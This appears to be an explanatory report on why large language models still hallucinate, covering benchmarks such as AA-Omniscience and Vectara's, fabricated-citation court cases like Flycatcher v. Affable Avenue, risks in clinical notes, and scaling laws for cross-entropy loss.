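# Hallucination in Large Language Models: Why Scaling Has Not Made Them Reliably Factual

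## What counts as a hallucination and how it is measured

Large language models, which run assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting one small piece at a time. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Newer models answer far more factual questions correctly than older ones, yet they still state falsehoods in the same tone as truths. The problem persists partly because of how models learn facts and partly because of how people count errors. Counting needs to be explained first because results can vary widely between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored about 10% on one well-known hallucination test and 50% on another.

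*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case in a question about which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 decision of the Arkansas Supreme Court. The correct answer is Faulkner County. "Polk County" is wrong, but Arkansas does have a Polk County, so a reader who doesn't know the case has no reason to doubt that answer.

### Basic terms

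A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The numbers inside the model that turn the input into those probabilities are called parameters. Large models have billions or even trillions of them. Whatever a model retains about the world is stored in its parameters, since it has no separate database of facts.

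Pretraining sets the parameters. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly nudges the parameters so that the tokens which really came next would have received a higher probability. The quantity this procedure minimises is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to xₜ, the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the sum, a token given 1/8 adds three bits, and a token the model was certain of adds nothing. The formula does not measure whether the text is true. A county's name is only one or two of the thousands of tokens in a law report, and if the report names the wrong county, a model that predicts the mistake gets a lower loss than one that predicts the correct name.

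A base model, which has only been pretrained, does little besides continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on examples of good answers and then reward the responses they prefer. Post-training strongly influences whether the assistant guesses when it lacks a fact or abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know.

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to claims match how often those claims are true. For example, about 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 80% are true. A well-calibrated model can still give mostly false answers. A model that assigns a probability of 1/365 to every possible birthday of a stranger is close to perfectly calibrated, but if it has to name a date, it will almost always name the wrong one.

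### Definitions

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) traces how the term's meaning changed. In early work on machine-written summaries, it meant text unfaithful to a supplied source. Intrinsic hallucinations contradicted the source, while extrinsic ones added material that nobody could verify from it. When people began asking models questions without supplying a source, the term came to include false claims about the world, and some authors also applied it to faulty reasoning and ignored instructions.

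An output can easily be unfaithful to its source without being false, or false without being unfaithful. Suppose a hospital letter gives the wrong birth year for a patient. A summary that copies the year is faithful to the letter but false, while one that corrects it without comment is true but unfaithful. A tester needs an independent record of the facts to catch the first error, but can catch the second by carefully comparing the summary with the letter. A model could be good at avoiding one kind of error and bad at avoiding the other, since factual accuracy draws on what its parameters hold and faithfulness depends on how closely it follows the text it is given.

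Abstention is distinct from hallucination. Kim and colleagues argue that a hallucination must be a confident error, because a confident falsehood, unlike an "I don't know", gives the reader no warning. Many researchers seem to agree but don't apply the distinction in their own work. In an audit of papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart, but only four said their own work had done so.

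The same paper divides confident errors by whether rewording the question helps. Kim and colleagues call an error a semantic illusion if some paraphrase, instruction or sampling setting brings out the right answer. People make a similar error when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark: they often answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If no variant brings out the right answer, the error is a confabulation, and the model probably lacks the fact or can't retrieve it. About ten paraphrases per question gave fairly stable labels, but the formal rules don't fully match these definitions. Under the rules, a model that abstains on the original question and answers one paraphrase correctly counts as having a semantic illusion, and a confident falsehood doesn't count as a hallucination if no variant gets a correct answer but one gets an "I don't know".

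### Questions without documents

The most informative public test of falsehoods about the world is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. According to Jackson and colleagues, a software agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones, and trials on models from many laboratories ensured the final set was hard. The model under test gets no documents or search engine and is instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

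A second model then sorts each response into one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. With c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and abstaining responses, the scores are:

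- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for an abstention or a partial answer. Overall scores range from −100 to 100.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes the questions the model got right. The error rate, which is the share of all responses that are false, equals the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) put GPT-5.5's accuracy at 57%, the highest of any model at the time, and its hallucination rate at 86%. Its error rate was therefore 86% of the 43% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 37%. Subtracting this from its accuracy gives an index of 20, which matches the value on Artificial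 Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for April 2026.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had an index of 26 and a hallucination rate of 36%, which imply an accuracy of about 46% and an error rate of about 20%. It answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.5 but had a higher index because it left roughly a third of the questions without a full answer, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
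|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (Nov 2025) | 16% | ≈22% | ≈62% | 26% | ≈−6 |
| GPT-5, high effort (Nov 2025) | 39% | ≈49% | ≈12% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (spring 2026) | 55% | ≈22% | ≈23% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Apr 2026) | ≈46% | ≈20% | ≈35% | 36% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | 57% | ≈37% | ≈6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Sep 2026) | 67% | ≈24% | ≈9% | ≈73% | 43 |

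*Values marked ≈ follow by arithmetic from the published ones; rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 100%.*

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrongly defined the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro, which can't both be shares of all answers because they add up to 142%. The same publisher's later *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* defines the rate correctly.

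Even when interpreted correctly, a low hallucination rate does not guarantee that the answers a model does give are correct. Jackson and colleagues class Claude 4.5 Haiku among the more reliable models because its hallucination rate is 26%. But it answered only 16% of questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, so more than half of its definite answers were false. That proportion was about the same for GPT-5, whose hallucination rate was three times as high.

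The size of the index's penalty for errors is also arbitrary. With a penalty of −1, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above one half. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and come fourth of the 36 models at launch, and they suggest that a later version might halve the penalty. Halving it would put GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, at roughly 38 to 36. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with the good of a true one, and no benchmark can decide that for its users.

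### The course of the scores

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and by March 2026 its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached 33. That twenty-point gain came from a drop in the hallucination rate from 88% to 50%, not from greater knowledge. Artificial Analysis listed the newer model's accuracy at 55%, against 56% for the older one.

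By September the top scores had risen again. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 43, the latter with a record accuracy of 67%. An index of 43 at that accuracy implies that Fable 5.1 answered about a quarter of all questions wrongly. That was a larger share than Claude Opus 4.7 had in April, even though Fable 5.1 had a higher index and answered far more questions correctly. The lowest hallucination rate on the page, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

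In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so they are not comparable with the old ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. By the same arithmetic as before, it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1 was right more often, on 68%, but was wrong on about 22%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of 4%, but its index is not among the top three, so it cannot have answered more than about 48% correctly. A leading model can now keep its false answers to around one in twenty on hard questions without any help from documents, but it leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer.

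### Summaries of documents

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a firm's own documents, runs the best-known test of faithfulness. Models summarise articles from an unpublished collection, and an automatic detector compares each summary with its article. The score is the share of summaries that the detector finds inconsistent. The company's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* acknowledges that such detectors have limitations and proposes a replacement in which a language model judges the summaries using human-annotated examples.

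Vectara's figures are very different from those of AA-Omniscience. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a second-hand and fairly obscure source, gives Vectara's March 2026 results as 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Gemini the best of the models it compared from three companies. On AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than Claude Opus 4.7. This is only weak evidence that the rankings reverse, since the Claude models differ, but there is little reason to expect the rankings to agree, because a model can copy accurately from a page without deciding whether it knows the answer. Intelligibberish also makes the practical objection that people usually ask chatbots about things they don't know and seldom ask for summaries of text they already have.

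### Doubts about the tests

Tests count some answers as hallucinations only because of how they are graded. The instructions to AA-Omniscience's grading model include a question about which version of NumPy, a software library, introduced a certain feature. The reference answer is "1.5.0", and the instructions mark "1.5" as incorrect while describing it as "correct but incomplete", though few people would call that answer a hallucination. The benchmark's questions are also all in English and rely heavily on American and British sources. Their makers chose them for difficulty, so the hallucination rates are a poor guide to how often a model errs in everyday use. There is little evidence so far for the common worry that developers train their models on the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 correlate at 0.991.

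It also matters who runs the test. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that Google's own factuality benchmark treats Wikipedia as the truth, tests models under artificial conditions and ranks a Google model first.

Kim and colleagues point out that asking each question only once cannot show whether a model lacks a fact or would have produced it if the question were worded differently. These two problems need different remedies. They re-examined 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the methods for reducing errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The detection methods flagged openly uncertain responses more often than confident falsehoods, although readers most need the confident falsehoods flagged.

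Finally, a test with "hallucination" in its name can omit the kind its users fear most. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a check on legal documents written by AI systems. It looks for contradictions of the case file, content that is not in the file, and claims about the matter with no basis in the record. It does not cover citations to case law or statutes, so a memo based on an invented precedent could pass.

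## What false statements cost in law and medicine

One invented precedent can discredit an otherwise correct legal brief. A lawyer therefore needs to know how likely the whole brief is to be free of false citations, and a low error rate per citation can hide a high risk for the brief. Suppose a brief has 60 citations and each has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the rest. The chance that all 60 are sound is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one false citation is about 45%. To reduce that chance to below 1%, the error rate per citation would have to be below about 0.017%, or one in 6,000.

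| Chance that any one citation is false | At least one false in 10 | At least one false in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.017% | 0.2% | 1% |

Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because a model tends to build on false statements it has already made, so its errors often cluster. For the same average error rate, clustering means that fewer briefs contain false citations, but those that do contain more of them.

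Checking can make up the difference if it is thorough enough. To get from 1% to 0.017%, a checker has to catch more than 98% of the false citations. The checking also takes time, which counts against whatever time the model saved. Roughly, using a model is worthwhile only if

S > C + n · p · (1 − d) · H

Here S is the value of the time saved, C is the cost of checking, n is the number of statements, p is the chance that each is false, d is the share of false statements that the checker catches, and H is the average harm from each one the checker misses. H is close to zero for a birthday speech, so it needs little checking. For a court filing or a prescription, H can be so large that even a very accurate model is not worth using unchecked.

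### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

A brief in a New York trademark suit cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued Affable Avenue and other businesses, and in June 2025 Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, asked the court to dismiss the claims. According to Judge Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, told Feldman that at least 13 of his cases did not exist and that eight real ones did not contain the words he had quoted from them. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive research subscription and could not verify some citations, and he asked MacMull to check his new draft. MacMull refused and wrote to the court.

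Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. His response invoked the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal and contained another false citation, a quotation attributed to *Mata v. Avianca* that came from a law firm's article about that case. *Mata* is the best-known case of this kind. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, the lawyers in *Mata* filed at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them $5,000 in June 2023.

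In August, with a hearing on his conduct already scheduled, Feldman offered the court another brief. It relied on a case that does not exist, "Himmelstein v. Comcast", and the volume and page he gave for it are in the middle of a criminal appeal. He had meant a Himmelstein case from New York's highest court, which he had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit.

At the hearing, Affable's lawyer testified that he had put the original brief through three rounds of review by AI programs. He had not checked the citations himself. When Judge Failla said that a quarter of his cases were hallucinations, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60. She accepted that AI had invented the cases but did not believe his other explanation, that the checking programs had introduced the errors. In February 2026 she found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against Affable, which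 therefore lost without a decision on the merits of its defence.

In October, Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 of the $43,086.59 requested in fees and costs, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). She cut the fees by a tenth, largely because Feldman practises alone and had limited means. The article calls the recipient the plaintiff's counsel, but Failla's February opinion allowed MacMull, who acted for a co-defendant, to apply for fees. Eslinger (2026), in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, also reports that the money goes to the lawyers who uncovered the problem.

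Courts can sanction a lawyer for fake citations even if most of the citations are accurate. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* discusses another case, *LeTennier*, in which a lawyer responsible for 23 fake citations argued that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction. Using the same sort of program to correct the mistakes also failed in a Louisiana case described in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). After a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions or misrepresented them.

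### How often courts find invented law

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began his database in April 2025 after noticing while teaching how little data there was on the subject. He normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, but he also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The Straits Times reported that by June 2026 he had about 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest count, 2,334 on 23 November.

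These figures can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many other filings drew on AI and contained no errors, or contained errors that everyone missed. A case gets onto the list only if someone notices the error, a court writes about it and Charlotin hears of the decision, which is more likely in the United States because court records are easier to obtain there. The list also includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data and so has an interest in the subject, counted the American entries on 12 October. Of the 1,492 entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers, and only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction.

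It is hard to tell whether the problem is growing. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But the worldwide count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by the time of Robert's article. Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) also reports both declines.

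Some of this decline may disappear as older decisions are added to the list. The list grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but by then it had only 117 for the fourth quarter. If entries are assigned to quarters by the date of the decision, at least 33 of the new ones came from earlier quarters. That is not enough to cancel the fall since the first quarter, but more will presumably follow. A separate count in Canada shows no fall. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that the website Courtready.ca found 8 decisions for 2024, 104 for 2025 and 146 for 2026 up to 24 September.

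Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* offers some independent support, though it is a second-hand account of an analysis that *Nature* had reported. Researchers collected prompts that had exposed 50 faults described in earlier publications and gave them to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never cited academic sources that did not exist. The analysis was a blog post without peer review, and scholarly references are not court decisions, so this is suggestive at best. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, noted that fabricated references in scientific papers have nonetheless increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. The number of false citations that reach readers depends on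 how much text people generate as well as how often models err.

Legal Reader reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors in court filings and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Charlotin attributes the invented cases to the fixed format of legal citations, which is easy to reproduce without a real case behind it. Invented cases are also the easiest errors to catch, since a search for the citation will usually expose them. Catching a misdescription requires reading and understanding the decision.

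In November 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had made both kinds of error. WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) reports that she cited four cases that AI invented and made false statements to a judge about where they came from. She also cited seven real cases that either lacked the quotations she attributed to them or did not support her argument. If newer models mostly stop inventing cases, errors of the second kind will make up a larger share of those that remain. In the inequality above, p would fall but so would d, so the benefit would be smaller than if only p fell.

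The money at stake is often modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38. These figures include fee awards as well as fines. If a lawyer files the 60-citation brief unchecked, with a 1% error rate, there is a 45% chance that it contains at least one false citation. If that would cost the lawyer $3,000, the expected cost is about $1,360. Checking each citation for five minutes would take five hours and cost $2,875 at the $575 an hour that Failla accepted for MacMull. A lawyer who cared only about typical fines might conclude that checking costs more than it saves, particularly as many errors go unnoticed.

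That calculation leaves out most of the harm. Affable lost its defence, and the Ohio lawyer lost her right to practise. Opponents and judges also spend hours looking for decisions that don't exist, and the author of the brief seldom pays for all of that time. Fee awards such as MacMull's make the person responsible pay some of the cost and give opposing lawyers a reason to check for fabricated citations.

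### Legal research tools

Publishers of legal databases sell AI tools that search for real documents and base their answers on them. Some advertised this as a cure for hallucination. The main test of that claim is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford. They registered their design in advance, which makes it harder to choose the analysis after seeing the results, and tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than the general-purpose model GPT-4 but far too often for anyone to rely on the answers unchecked. At 17%, a lawyer who asked ten similar questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucination, if the errors were independent.

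It is unclear how far this applies to today's products, because the vendors have changed their tools since the study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), appeared as a preprint in May 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution for that reason. The figures still circulate as if they were current. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the 17% to 33% range in the present tense.

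Court decisions show that the problem persists, but not how common it is. In *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The court warned that the risk remains even when the tool comes from a trusted legal publisher. Vaquill counted roughly 30 to 40 American entries that name a product sold to lawyers, and about 57 that name ChatGPT or another GPT model. These counts don't show how the specialised tools compare with ChatGPT in reliability, because four-fifths of the lawyers' entries do not identify the tool and nobody has measured how much lawyers use each one.

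### Medicine

Clinics use language models to turn recorded consultations into notes, summarise records and answer clinicians' questions. If a note contained 30 statements, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error would be about 26%. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would then have about five faulty notes to correct. Most of the errors would be harmless, such as recording that a cough began on Monday instead of Tuesday, but some would be serious, such as giving ten times the right dose or dropping the "no" from "no known allergies".

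False statements are probably also harder to catch in a clinic than in court. Anyone with access to a law library can look up a case, and the opposing side gains by finding that it doesn't exist. The only full record of a consultation is the recording, if the clinic has kept it. Otherwise the doctor has to check the note against her own memory, perhaps at the end of a long day, and no opponent is looking for mistakes. The patient, who bears the harm, may never see the note.

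A hospital can't choose between two products by their error rates alone. Suppose that 2% of one product's statements are false and doctors catch 95% of these, so that 0.1% of all statements are false and get through. Suppose that only 0.5% of a second product's statements are false, but doctors catch just half of them. Then 0.25% get through, and the more accurate product is more dangerous. These numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible because people tend to check less carefully when a tool is nearly always right. A useful trial would therefore record how serious the errors were and how many of them clinicians corrected in ordinary work. It would also have to count omissions, because a note that leaves out an allergy doesn't raise the hallucination rate but puts the patient in the same danger as a note that records the allergy wrongly.

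### What the rules require

American lawyers' duty to check their filings predates language models. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requires lawyers at the very least to read the authorities they rely on. Applying that rule, Failla found that Feldman would have broken Rule 11 by citing cases he had not read, even if his account of the errors had been true.

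The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 allows the degree of verification to vary with the tool and the task, and tells managers in law firms to set clear policies on AI. *Park* sets a fixed minimum, which limits how much time a model can save. A lawyer who uses one may spend less time searching and drafting, but must still read every case cited in the brief.

Courts disagree about whether they need new rules. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one set of American court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a special certificate for AI use but decided against it. When it fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*, its reasoning concerned honesty more than technology. The court thought it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility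 and been more forthcoming.

The EU AI Act also places duties on developers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their life, and developers must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. These duties are now due to apply from December 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law and systems that triage emergency patients, but not a chatbot that a lawyer uses to draft a brief. Article 15 sets no maximum error rate, so much will depend on which metric a developer declares. For example, a developer could report high accuracy per statement even if a quarter of the finished documents contained an error.

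In the United States, software that supports clinicians' decisions can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Much like *Park* in law, this condition depends on a professional who looks at the underlying evidence. But being able to review a recommendation is weaker protection than having a duty to review it, and a clinician with ten minutes per patient might not do so.

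### Comparison with unaided work

None of this implies that professionals should avoid language models. Failla stressed that she did not object to using AI in legal research and writing, only to Feldman's refusal to verify what it produced. Charlotin, who has probably read more of these decisions than anyone, told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. He has also observed that some lawyers win despite hallucinated citations because they are right on the merits.

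The benefits may be largest for people who can't afford a lawyer. They also get caught most often, accounting for about 59% of the American entries in Vaquill's count and 83% of the Canadian decisions that Droit-inc describes. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Quebec Superior Court, said in August 2026 that filings by people without lawyers are now better written but contain more fictitious references, which the courts have to check one by one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of those people would otherwise have failed to put a sound argument into words, which the databases of errors don't record.

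Lawyers misquoted cases and misread decisions long before ChatGPT, but Charlotin's list can't show how AI compares with them because it excludes false citations that did not come from AI. A fair test would give similar work to professionals with and without a model, have reviewers grade it without knowing which was which, and count both the errors the model introduced and those it prevented. Suppose doctors working alone make a serious mistake in 10 of every 100 cases, and a model helps them avoid three of these but causes one new mistake. They would then make eight mistakes instead of ten, and patients would be better off even though the model sometimes states falsehoods. If the model caused four new mistakes, the total would rise to eleven and patients would be worse off, even if it had answered most questions correctly.

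## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

Developers can forecast a language model's cross-entropy loss quite accurately before they train it. They train a series of small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to the results, and extend it to the size they plan to train. Loss has fallen steadily with size and data, but false statements need not become rarer at the same rate, because the loss is an average over all text and only a small part of any text depends on an obscure fact.

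### The laws and their revisions

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the laws that made the idea influential:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

Here L is the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and D is the number of training tokens. N now stands for the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants with no deeper meaning, since they depend on how software cuts text into tokens. The first law applies when model size is the bottleneck, the second when data are. A third formula covers both at once, with a and b for the two exponents:

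L(N, D) = [(N₀ / N)^(a/b) + D₀ / D]^b

The data came from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95.

Taken literally, these formulas let the loss fall to zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict every word that a person will write. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve must flatten at some point. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built a floor into the formula and fitted it to over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens:

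L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

The two groups gave different advice on how to use more computing power. With ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used only 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both about equally. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the small models in the earlier study and partly to its use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much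 computation as training Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every task.

But their constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published figure and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error.

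| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit (2022) | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Refit (2024) | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

The original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter for the lowest loss on a fixed compute budget. The refit implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. Developers now often exceed this ratio on purpose, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

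### What a rare fact adds to the loss

With the refitted constants, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97 nats for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a difference of 1.3%. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, Chinchilla answered 35.5% of the questions correctly and Gopher 28.2%, both without documents to consult. The model with the lower loss was more accurate, but the size of the difference in loss gave little indication of how much more accurate it was. By the same formula, Chinchilla's loss was within 9% of the lowest that any model could reach, yet it got almost two-thirds of the questions wrong.

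Part of the explanation is that most tokens are easy to predict. In the sentence "Rosa Lindqvist was born on 14 March", grammar and common usage are enough to predict "born" and "on", and only the date depends on a fact about her. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of openly available models of different sizes. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and most of the average loss came from a minority of tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits each.

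An unknown birthday falls in that range. If all 365 days are equally likely, the right one costs log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a trillion tokens of text state the birthdays of a billion people, once each. A model that knew every one of them would have a lower average loss than a model that knew none, by

10⁹ × 8.5 / 10¹² = 0.0085 bits per token.

The two models' losses differ by only 0.3% of Chinchilla's predicted loss, which is about 2.85 bits per token. According to the formula, doubling Chinchilla's parameters on the same data would reduce the loss by roughly three times that difference. Yet when asked for birthdays, one model would always be right and the other almost always wrong. A developer who tracked only the loss could see steady improvement for years while most long-tail facts remained unlearned.

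Birthdays are only one kind of fact. If one token in a hundred depended on something equally obscure, those tokens would add 0.085 bits to the average loss, which a developer would notice. The average would still not show which facts the model had learned. Many high-loss tokens have nothing to do with facts, such as the first word of a sentence that could have begun in a dozen ways. And if no model in a scaling study learned a certain group of facts, those facts added the same amount to every model's loss, so the fit may include that amount in the unavoidable floor E.

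Loss also depends on the probability the model assigns to the right answer, but a user sees only the answer it gives. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct date from 1/365 to 1/4, while another date has a probability of 1/2. The loss falls by 6.5 bits, but the most likely answer is still wrong. If further training raises the correct date's probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the loss falls by only about 0.6 bits, but this can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

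### Learning in order of frequency

Researchers don't agree on why loss follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the question unresolved. Michaud and colleagues offer the explanation most relevant to facts. They suppose that a model learns indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. In their account, a model has either learned a given quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

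The power law then follows from the frequencies. Rank the quanta from most to least used, and let the chance that a random token needs the k-th one be

pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose also that learning any quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. A model that has learned only the first n quanta still has higher loss on tokens that need any of the others, so its loss above the floor is proportional to the sum of pₖ over all k > n. That sum is roughly proportional to n^−α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α.

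The amount of training data sets a separate limit. If a model has to see τ examples of a quantum to learn it, the last quantum it learns is the nth, where D · pₙ = τ. Then n is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^−(α/(α+1)).

Michaud and colleagues first tried this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. The networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, mostly the common ones before the rare ones, but the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

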